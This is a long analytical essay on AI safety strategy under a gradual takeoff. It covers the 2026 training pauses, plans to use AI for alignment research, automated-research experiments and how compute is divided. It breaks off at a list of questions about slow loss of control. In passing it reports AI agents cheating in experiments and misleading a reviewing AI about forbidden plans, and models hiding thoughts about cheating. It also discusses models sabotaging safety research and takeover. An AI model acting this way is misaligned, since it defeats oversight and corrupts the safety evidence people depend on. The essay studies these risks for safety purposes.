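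The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of evidence about a model's behaviour changing what a company sold. But a company can still use an unreleased model internally, so shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow the development of the next model.

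Anthropic's delay was the longest, but the company denies that any incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It is continuing smaller research projects during the delay, and these will make up some of the lost time. It will extend the delay if security is not good enough by January.

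OpenAI also told Axios in August that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, because it was tightening its standards as its models grew more capable. Only the September pause was clearly a response to a particular incident. The other measures may have had as much to do with the capabilities companies expected in their next models as with the incidents.

### How the delays compare with the forecast

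Christiano's lower forecast of three months, or about 91 days, is the fairer comparison, since nothing in 2026 resembled a nearly successful AI takeover attempt. OpenAI's two pauses of known length total 25 days, or 27% of that forecast, and Anthropic's six weeks come to 46%. Adding the two companies' delays together would be wrong, because a month lost at each does not set the field back by two months. Even the separate figures are probably too high, because both companies continued other work.

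So far, warnings and concern have caused less delay than Christiano expected. But his forecast was presumably about the total delay before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and there may be more pauses. Anthropic's pause alone would reach the bottom of his range if it lasted another seven weeks.

A company acting alone can delay the most advanced AI only by as much as its lead. If a company two months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for four months, the rival will make the next advance after two. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. If those gaps held and Chinese developers kept going, the American companies could together delay the most advanced AI by three to six months, but a delay of one to two years would generally require China to slow down as well.

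Companies have held back finished models for longer than they have stopped training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That four-month delay is within Christiano's range, but it began before these incidents came to light and only postponed the use of an existing model.

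### Promises and agreements

Much of the public response came as statements. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down (EconoTimes, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, 2026). He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a start, and if the evaluators get real access, their work could improve the evidence behind many later decisions.

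The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes.

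The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold a wider dialogue, with another exchange due by November. A working channel could help if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other and officials there suspected the attack was deliberate. The agreement doesn't commit either government to slowing AI development.

The companies' promises were still not legally binding. On 30 November, Amodei was still asking Congress for legislation, because he thought voluntary steps by individual companies were insufficient. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. This is a striking position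 for OpenAI, but it has not yet led to the halt of a training run.

Alfour warned in 2022 that it would be hard to distinguish spending on alignment from spending to save face after a small accident. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging a pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that something really was delayed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in a filing to investors in October, before its shares began trading, and a false statement there carries legal risk. There is more concrete evidence that OpenAI's response was real, because the company cancelled a release, cut off internet access and let outsiders look for remaining flaws.

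### Whether competition kept the response small

One explanation for the short pauses is that the companies would have paused for longer if their rivals had paused too. They do say that a pause sets them back against rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. According to Yicai, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

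Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics also worry a slowdown led by the largest companies could entrench those companies just as others are trying to catch up. A government that dislikes regulation can use that argument even when the danger from AI is real. Zvi adds that Anthropic helps create the pressure it complains about, because its strategy is to set an example from the front of the field, and staying there pushes others to race.

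But competition doesn't explain everything. OpenAI ended its September pause once it had repaired the flaws it had found, so the pause may have been short partly because the repairs were quick. Safety work also didn't stop either company from selling new products. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and that its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them at the time. If a six-week delay did so little harm to Anthropic, it could perhaps have delayed longer.

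Which safety work helps most depends on which of the two explanations is right. If pauses end when the known problems are fixed, researchers can lengthen a pause by finding deeper problems and make better use of it by preparing better repairs. If pauses end because a rival is catching up, finding ways for companies and governments to verify that everyone else has stopped would help more.

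## Using AI systems to do safety work

Training pauses as short as those of 2026 give human researchers little time to discover anything. AI systems that could do research might discover much more in a short pause, and the largest AI companies have built their long-term safety plans around that hope. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to give AI a growing role in making later AI safe. This advantage depends on a gradual takeoff more than the others people claim for it, because it requires AI that is good enough to do research but still too weak to take over.

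### How the plan works

The fullest statement of the plan comes from Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In outline, it goes like this:

1. AI systems become able to speed up safety research a great deal, but can't overpower people who have taken sensible precautions.
2. Developers hold AI near that level for as long as they can.
3. They turn a large part of their AI labour from making AI more capable to making it safe.
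4. People check the results, with help from other AI systems.
5. Developers use whatever holds up to make the next generation safe, and that generation helps with its successor.

Carlsmith calls the range of abilities in the first step the "sweet spot". He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI, which helps build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use makes it possible to use stronger AI safely. The second loop has to stay ahead of the first or help people slow it down. He considers alignment research the most important use of AI labour, but AI could also test models, forecast risks, repair insecure software and help governments negotiate.

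He suggests that if people can hold AI back for only a limited time, they should probably do so during the sweet spot, because they would have little AI help if they delayed earlier and would be working with systems that could take over if they delayed later. But he admits that early restraint may make later restraint easier, and that people have good reason to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

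Christiano supplied two of the plan's premises in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He also thinks checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so people could use ideas they would never have had themselves. Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't check the AI work that mattered most. Even if both premises are true, safety research could still fall behind, as a simple calculation shows.

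### How much work fits into the safety window

The *safety window* is the time between AI becoming useful for safety research and AI becoming too powerful to correct. Suppose that AI does part of a job *k* times as fast as people did, and that a fraction *f* of the job can't go any faster. The whole job then goes

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

times as fast. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

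Suppose AI can't speed up 20% of safety research but makes the rest ten times as fast. Safety research as a whole then goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast, so a 12-month window yields about 43 months of work at the old pace. If only 5% of capabilities research can't be sped up, that research goes 6.9 times as fast and yields about 83 months of work in the same year. AI would then have advanced by nearly seven years, while safety research would have advanced by about three and a half.

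The need to check results is one reason AI might not speed up all of safety research. If people have to check everything, and checking a result takes a fifth as long as producing it did, research can go at most five times as fast, however good the AI is. Christiano's second premise makes the plan possible but limits what it can achieve, unless people accept some work unchecked. It is worth reducing the share of work that AI can't speed up. If that share is 20%, even infinitely fast AI would yield only 60 months of progress in a year. Cutting it to 10% would yield 63 months with AI that is only ten times as fast.

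The result also depends on how much AI labour goes to safety. Cotra imagines a company whose AI could do the work of 100,000 very capable people, and guesses that perhaps 100 of those workers would be on safety. Suppose the tenfold speed-up takes 1,000 workers, and that the speed of the part AI can do is proportional to the number of workers. The table shows how many months of safety research, at the old pace, each window would yield.

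| AI workers on safety | Speed of the part AI can do | 6-month window | 12-month window | 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 1× | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 500 (0.5%) | 5× | 17 | 33 | 67 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 10× | 21 | 43 | 86 |
| 10,000 (10%) | 100× | 29 | 58 | 115 |

With only 100 workers, AI brings no gain in this example. The first few hundred extra workers help a lot, but after that the resistant 20% limits progress. Going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 adds about 7 months of progress in a 12-month window, while doubling the window to 24 months adds 43.

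Moving a small share of labour to safety mainly speeds up safety research, but moving a very large share can also lengthen the window, because it slows capabilities research. If the company moved half its AI workers to safety, and the automated part of its capabilities research went half as fast, its capabilities research as a whole would go 4.2 times as fast instead of 6.9. The window would grow from 12 months to about 20 and yield nearly 100 months of safety work. This works only if no rival uses the extra time to overtake the company.

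Cotra thinks the plan needs a window of at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown. Her default guess is that the window will last about 12 months, which leaves hardly any margin. She doesn't think a year would be enough to get everything in order. If a clear warning came, she would want the world to take ten or twenty years to make the same progress. She would rather see AI advance slowly throughout than stop for a decade and then jump.

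The useful part of the window could be shorter still if AI becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at safety research. In Cotra's bad case, AI is brilliant at making the next model learn more efficiently but poor at everything else, so months of automated progress would pass without producing a system that safety researchers could use. She is somewhat reassured because much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and her friends who do it already get large speed-ups from AI. A company could also use its automated researchers to develop the skills its AI lacks. She expects AI to be much less help with moral philosophy, policy design or negotiation.

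### What AI researchers managed in 2026

An Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tried the plan on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

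For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the small model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and gave each up to eight hours to propose a method. These proposals covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that result.

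This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans had one attempt each and couldn't revise it after seeing the score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150. The difference in cost is harder to explain away. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, excluding GPUs, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents off with a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

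A smaller experiment came closer to the last step of the plan because it used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

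Agents like these could be the later researchers that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected, arriving sooner and in greater numbers than they imagined. A researcher who spends this year refining a fix for sycophancy is doing work that AI may soon do for a few dollars an hour. Building a good test for a failure that nobody can yet measure would instead give all those agents something to work on.

The same model did much worse when it had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model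 had changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as if reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona project, the agent had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but settled on an approach after five. When reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of reconsidering the design. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could help, which one of the authors called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

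Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the weaknesses were not subtle, and almost all of them appeared again when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team plans to try newer models, which may do better.

OpenAI's claim about its own systems fits between these results. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Later that month OpenAI said that fully autonomous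 self-improvement is not happening today, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*.

So AI can already do a good deal of safety research when someone has defined the problem and how to score the results. The resistant fraction in the calculation is small for this work, but still large for deciding which questions to ask, which evidence would settle them and when to give up on an idea.

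### Research that is hard to judge

Much of the research the plan eventually needs can't be scored. Whether an alignment approach would still work on a system far more intelligent than its overseers is partly a conceptual question, and nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it. Carlsmith treats evaluation as the main barrier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use the results to help automate the conceptual work. He thinks "we have a real shot" but sees many ways to fail.

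Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that using AI systems to do safety work could end in catastrophe even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They worry about research tasks that are hard for people to supervise because there is no clear criterion of success. If people's judgement on such a task is systematically wrong, they will miss the AI's mistakes. A developer could then get a compelling but badly mistaken safety assessment and release a misaligned system in good faith.

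For example, suppose 200 automated experiments all find that a model is safe, but all of them rely on a kind of test that the model can recognise. The hundredth experiment makes everyone more confident but provides no new evidence. Human researchers make this mistake too, but they usually have rivals who are eager to find faults in their methods, whereas 200 copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw.

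A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong thought the difficulty might be impossible to remove, because capabilities research can ultimately aim at objective measures such as revenue, while people can judge alignment only by their own fallible standards. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure. If these differences make capabilities research inherently easier to automate, no amount of effort will make alignment research equally easy to automate.

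Effort can narrow some of the gap, though. The agents in Anthropic's experiment could work on deception only because earlier researchers had found ways to measure it. But Chen and colleagues accept that their method has no target when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also expect the harder failures to appear only in tasks that take an AI days. Each attempted fix would then take far longer than 30 minutes to test, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

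Kirgis and colleagues' study gives some support to the premise that checking is easier than producing. The human reviewers easily recognised bad research, and so did an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. However, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. The AI reviewer also listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Safety decisions need a harder kind of checking, because someone has to establish that work which looks excellent contains no hidden error.

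### Help from systems that may be misaligned

Carlsmith quotes a 2024 work by Leahy and colleagues, who call it an "ordering error" to rely on AI for alignment research before anyone has aligned the AI. He takes two versions of this objection seriously. A misaligned AI might work properly on making AI more capable while sabotaging research that could expose or correct it. And any AI capable enough to be of real help might already be able to take over, which would leave no period when AI could do this work safely.

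Rob Wiblin suggested to Cotra that alignment research might therefore be the worst job to give such a system. Cotra disagreed because a misaligned AI would have reasons to spoil other protective work too. For instance, it might do a bad job of helping people prepare for a biological weapon so that it could still threaten them with one. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems that they don't fully trust. Shah and his DeepMind colleagues, by contrast, think the helper has to be aligned. These views are compatible if distrusted AI does the first, easily checked work and that work makes its successors trustworthy. But the later research is the hardest to check, so by then the plan relies heavily on the AI being aligned.

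AI agents doing research already misbehave often enough for the problem to be studied. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In about two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In a few, it described a forbidden plan misleadingly to try to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. However, the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

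Developers can also test a model for sabotage before giving it any safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute gave the models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and watched for attempts to undermine safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

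Monitoring AI systems that do research doesn't have to take much computing power. With OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20%, a fixed budget produces about a sixth less research. Human attention is much scarcer. Cotra points out that checking everything would slow the research, but that stopping could give AI the power to take over. A way to identify which results people can safely leave unchecked would help the plan more than a faster AI would.

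### How much of the labour safety would get

Cotra thinks companies probably won't put enough of their AI labour into the plan, and she considers this a more likely reason for it to fail than misalignment. When that labour becomes most useful for safety, it will also be most useful for getting ahead, and each company will fear its competitors. No company had committed a specific share of its AI labour to safety when she recorded the interview in October 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*.

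No large developer appears to have done so since, although Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its computing use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which also introduced the company's index of AI-led research, proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its own research and development computing in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This safety share is much larger than Cotra's 100 workers in 100,000, but it measures computing power, not AI labour, and an estimate for one week in July does not show how much would go to safety when AI takes over the research.

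Companies might not keep even a definite promise. In 2023, OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team trying to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments about pausing.

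Cotra would like companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety in steps as AI improves, because a large company that has to change direction suddenly will probably dither. An agreement among competitors to use, say, half of their computing power for safety might break antitrust law. A legal minimum would avoid that problem, but inspectors would have to tell safety research from capabilities research, and Cotra doubts that governments have the technical expertise to do it. Even researchers can't always tell the two apart, since an AI that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and a better product.

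Organisations outside the AI companies could buy some of the AI labour. Cotra was considering whether Open Philanthropy, the foundation she then worked for (now called Coefficient Giving), should have billions of dollars ready to spend on it. The leading company might refuse to sell access to its best model, or might charge more than a funder could afford because it could use the same chips to improve its own AI. A funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers. Cotra expects several companies to be closely matched and still selling their models when the window opens, but she is very unsure how long that would last.

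How much a company loses by doing safety research also depends on where it gets the computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. In the model, if the company takes computing power for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, so it doesn't fall behind in research. But it loses some of the business that pays for the research, so it might need a regulator to make its rivals do the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed legal minimum shares of computing power for both customers and safety research.

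If full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety work early cuts that to 51% in the model. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well improves either result by less than a percentage point. These results come from an economic model with assumed numbers and are not evidence about whether AI can do the research. But they show again that safety work can be more tractable in one case and have more leverage in another. The extra work removes a larger share of the risk in the safer case, 44% against 32%, but lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than twice as many percentage points in the more dangerous one.

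## What safety work done before takeoff can add

When AI agents can do research for a few dollars an hour, it is harder to say what a person should work on today. If takeoff is gradual, most safety work will probably happen during it, and far more people and AI systems will work on safety than do now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that early research should aim at fast takeoff instead. But someone who expects a gradual takeoff can also look for work that later researchers will need but won't think to do or won't have time for.

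### Collaborating with later researchers

Shlegeris reached this view after he came to expect a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, he writes that alignment in a fast takeoff is much like a normal research field, where people try to solve a technical problem because they want it solved. In a gradual takeoff, today's researchers are in "a weird collaboration across time" with a larger group who will be in charge of aligning powerful systems. He fears that this group won't be cautious enough in some ways, or won't plan far enough ahead. Researchers choosing a project today therefore have to predict what will be obvious to the later group, and when.

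This changed how he saw some prosaic alignment research, such as work on AI-assisted evaluation. Suppose a developer trains a model by having people grade its answers, and the answers become too long or technical for the graders to check. The developer can ask an existing model to point out errors, and the graders can consider its comments. Christiano's *iterated distillation and amplification*, or IDA, builds on a similar step. A person working with AI assistants produces better answers than the person could alone, and a new model learns to give such answers by itself. That model then becomes the next assistant.

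Shlegeris came to think that developers would obviously do the simple versions of this anyway, because they would already be using their models to answer questions. His slogan, which he called slightly exaggerated, was "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". On this reading, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had worked out how far an approach that others would have tried anyway could go. Shlegeris was less sure that developers would push these methods to their limits.

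Developers have since behaved much as Shlegeris predicted, and OpenAI now uses some models to monitor others. He would want early researchers to look for less obvious limits, such as the fact that penalising a model's thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide them. But OpenAI's own researchers helped find that limit, so it isn't easy to predict what industry will neglect.

Industry may do a large amount of work and still not address the important problems. Suppose engineers make a self-driving car behave well by adding a thousand special rules, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. Neither the rules nor the practice of adding them would help much with a system that can do almost anything. Early researchers should therefore ask which later work would replace theirs, not just how many people will hold alignment jobs.

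Early work falls roughly into four kinds: work that later researchers would soon repeat, tools that make those researchers more productive, institutions and people that take years to prepare, and evidence that is needed before a decision.

### Work that later researchers would soon repeat

A project loses most of its value if someone could soon repeat it with little effort. Anthropic's 2026 experiment, in which AI agents devised better fixes for known failures than human researchers did, is a good guide to such projects. Anthropic regards these failures as a natural place to start automating alignment research. Public benchmarks measure many of them, human researchers' time limits progress, and people can tell whether a fix has worked without relying on their own judgement. Anyone who starts a similar project by hand may be competing with AI agents before finishing it.

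In *you should delay engineering heavy research* (2025), AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka reviewed the papers he had contributed to in 2024 and judged half of them mistimed, although conferences had accepted all of them or probably would. One reported on a contest in attacking and defending language models. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the results depended on models that were soon out of date. Another was a 56-page study of how to check AI forecasts for consistency, which he thought might have been better as a quick 15-page paper.

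Paleka suggests assuming that coding time halves every year, then making an explicit case for doing a project now instead of in two years, when it would need a quarter of the engineering time. A project that now needs six months of programming and two months of other work would take 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 months after a two-year wait, a saving of 4.5 months. If it needed two months of programming and six of other work, waiting would save only 1.5 months.

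Waiting saves labour in both cases, but the result arrives much later. Paleka compares research to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because a researcher can switch to better tools halfway through a project. Postponing a project makes sense only if its result can wait and the researcher has something better to do in the meantime.

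Some repeatable work is still worth doing early for its side effects. Paleka thinks that even his mistimed projects made him a stronger researcher. Ord noted in 2014 that early research on specific problems can make a field academically credible and help it recruit. AI safety is much better established now, so credibility and recruitment are weaker reasons to run a routine experiment than they were then.

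### Tools and methods for later researchers

Tools keep their value when many people join the field, because each newcomer can use them. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Anthropic cites it as an example of the benchmarks that make automated alignment research measurable. Ren and colleagues could not have run hundreds of agents in 2025, but they could make it easier for others to use such agents later.

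*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues that tools built around today's models may stay useful after better models arrive. In the extreme, most of the value of safety work done before human effort becomes irrelevant could come from experiments on models no more capable than the current best. Future AI researchers might then do much of their work in test beds that people build now. The same argument supports work on methods for which there is a principled reason to expect success on much stronger models, because automated researchers could develop them further.

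Even an unfinished research plan can be a tool in this sense. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people can direct capable AI to continue a plan that humans would need decades to complete. Without such plans, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. This seems plausible, particularly since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing an approach. But a plan based on a mistaken idea could send thousands of AI agents in the wrong direction, so someone has to criticise it first.

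### Laws, institutions and trained people

Some preparations take years and have to start early, even if many more people will work on safety later. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) lists founding a research field or an organisation, completing a PhD, training students and rising through a government or large company. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their help.

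In a recent example, California legislators writing SB 53 could build on company safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but the law still came into force more than two years after Anthropic published its framework.

Safety work meant to pay off before takeoff can easily come too late. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, and a 35% chance that it will do so during the next one. On those figures, a project that pays off in January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, while one that pays off in January 2033 has a 37% chance. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, which would give slow projects more time.

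Forethought thinks outreach to school and university students is much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. It says the same about supporting politicians in junior offices, who need time to rise to more influential positions. It also warns that delaying work aimed at the later dates sometimes has drawbacks. Someone who puts off training students until takeoff is clearly under way will have no experienced people to hire.

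Institutions are also useful in more situations than most research results are. Ord observed in 2014 that political influence, money and committed people can go towards whatever final steps turn out to matter. A team of evaluators who can enter a company and understand its records would be useful whether the danger came from deception, theft or an unexpected kind of failure.

### Evidence before a decision

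The value of evidence depends on who will act on it and by when. For example, AI companies will at some point have to decide whether to trust AI with safety research that people can't fully check. Anthropic argues that researchers should ideally understand the evidence on alignment thoroughly before then, because a company that wrongly trusts its models may not notice if they sabotage the work.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 sabotage tests provide evidence that can help a company decide whether to hand its research over to AI. The results for the four models tested will soon be out of date, but the method may stay useful for longer. If the company got the same evidence after handing over its research, that evidence might only help explain what had gone wrong.

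Later AI researchers may not be able to supply this evidence themselves. Bowkis and colleagues note that estimating whether the next model is scheming involves several hard-to-check tasks. Human researchers can help by settling part of the dispute while they can still check the work, and by getting companies to say in advance which results would make them stop. A company that hasn't done this can always respond to worrying evidence by asking for more.

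### Research and persuasion that take years

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks people expect too much of last-minute safety work. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes *endgame safety* as the work people do just before, or even after, they start using AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Byrnes accepts that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can test the code of a system that doesn't exist yet. But he rejects the argument that, because researchers will know more by then, resources should move from today's research to the endgame.

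They will know more about AI, he argues, but they will be short of time, because someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system if they don't act soon. Hiring a hundred times as many people won't make everything happen a hundred times as fast. New concepts can take years to work out and more years to win acceptance. He thinks some of the holdouts against evolution and plate tectonics had to die before those fields could move on. Complex safety tools also take time to design and test, and new recruits need training.

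Seeing a failure in a nearly finished system may not help. Researchers might not know how to fix it, or might apply a patch that only makes a deceptive AI harder to catch. They might discover that the whole approach is wrong when there is no time to start again. If developers had known this earlier, they could have chosen a safer design before one approach was too far ahead for others to catch up.

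*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) quotes Ord's example from arms control of an idea that took a long time to find. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers in a way that each could verify. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half with a huge circular saw, where the other side's spy planes could see it. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. But more people working on the problem might have found this one sooner, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was necessary.

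AI weakens part of Byrnes's argument, because a faster thinker might shorten a sequence of dependent steps even though extra people can't. Suppose a safety measure needs four years of conceptual research, followed by two years to persuade officials and write the rules. At the normal pace, it won't fit into a four-year takeoff. If AI made the research go four times as fast, the whole process would take three years and fit. But if takeoff lasted 18 months, the two years of persuasion and rule-writing wouldn't fit even if the research were instantaneous.

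So the argument is strongest for persuasion and institutions, although events can speed those up too. Amodei called for AI companies to slow down only two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But he was still asking Congress for a law at the end of November, which suggests that opinions can change much faster than institutions.

### Whether time during takeoff is worth more

The opposing argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to dangers they have seen, and ordinary people can adapt to AI by using it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports that some people call most current work marginal for this reason. It suggests that they may just lack ideas, but says their reasoning has some logic.

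Some people go further and would reach takeoff sooner to make it longer, mainly because waiting may create an *overhang*, a stock of computing power or other resources that developers could suddenly use to make AI much stronger. If developers use these resources as they become available, later progress is limited by how quickly they can get more. Suppose this removes 12 months before takeoff and adds six months during it. That is worthwhile only if a month of safety work during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it. If it were worth ten times as much, gaining just over five weeks would be enough.

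It is hard to know whether giving up time before takeoff would make takeoff last longer. Byrnes objects that this depends on guessing which shortage will hold back AI, and in what order the shortages will arise. If takeoff comes sooner without lasting longer, safety researchers lose those years of work. *Slowing AI* agrees that the final period is roughly the more valuable one, but sees little conflict between gaining time now and gaining it later, because policies that slow dangerous AI now would make similar policies more likely in future. These are good reasons not to speed up AI because of this argument.

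Today's work also has value, even though later time is worth more. A funder can save money for takeoff, but researchers can't save their working hours, so they can only use them on work that will still be useful then. Someone who accepts Byrnes's argument should start clarifying concepts, begin negotiations that will take a long time, and train new people. Someone who gives more weight to the value of later time should build test beds, learn to direct AI researchers, and seek a position from which a company or government will listen. Paleka warns that good ideas from people without such influence may never reach the most advanced models.

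The two approaches often favour the same project. Suppose a researcher is worried that companies will hand safety work to a deceptive model. A year spent engineering a new way to train deception out of small models could be wasted, because AI agents might later repeat the work in days. The researcher could instead spend the year specifying what evidence would justify the handover and getting developers and regulators to accept that standard. Agents could run the experiments later, but they couldn't make up for a missed year of negotiation.

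## Whether a slow loss of human control can be prevented

Several researchers fear that people could lose control to AI through thousands of decisions that each look sensible. Evaluators can look for an AI that deceives its developers, and regulators can block its release, but neither can do much about this kind of failure. A gradual takeoff also leaves more time for it than a fast one. If nobody can prevent it, the extra time for safety work is worth less than it seems.

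### Four questions about a slow failure

Whether extra effort can prevent a slow failure depends on four questions:

1. Can people see the harm while it is still small?
2. Can they identify its cause?
3. Does someone have both the power and the motive to act?
4. Can people reverse the harm if they act late?

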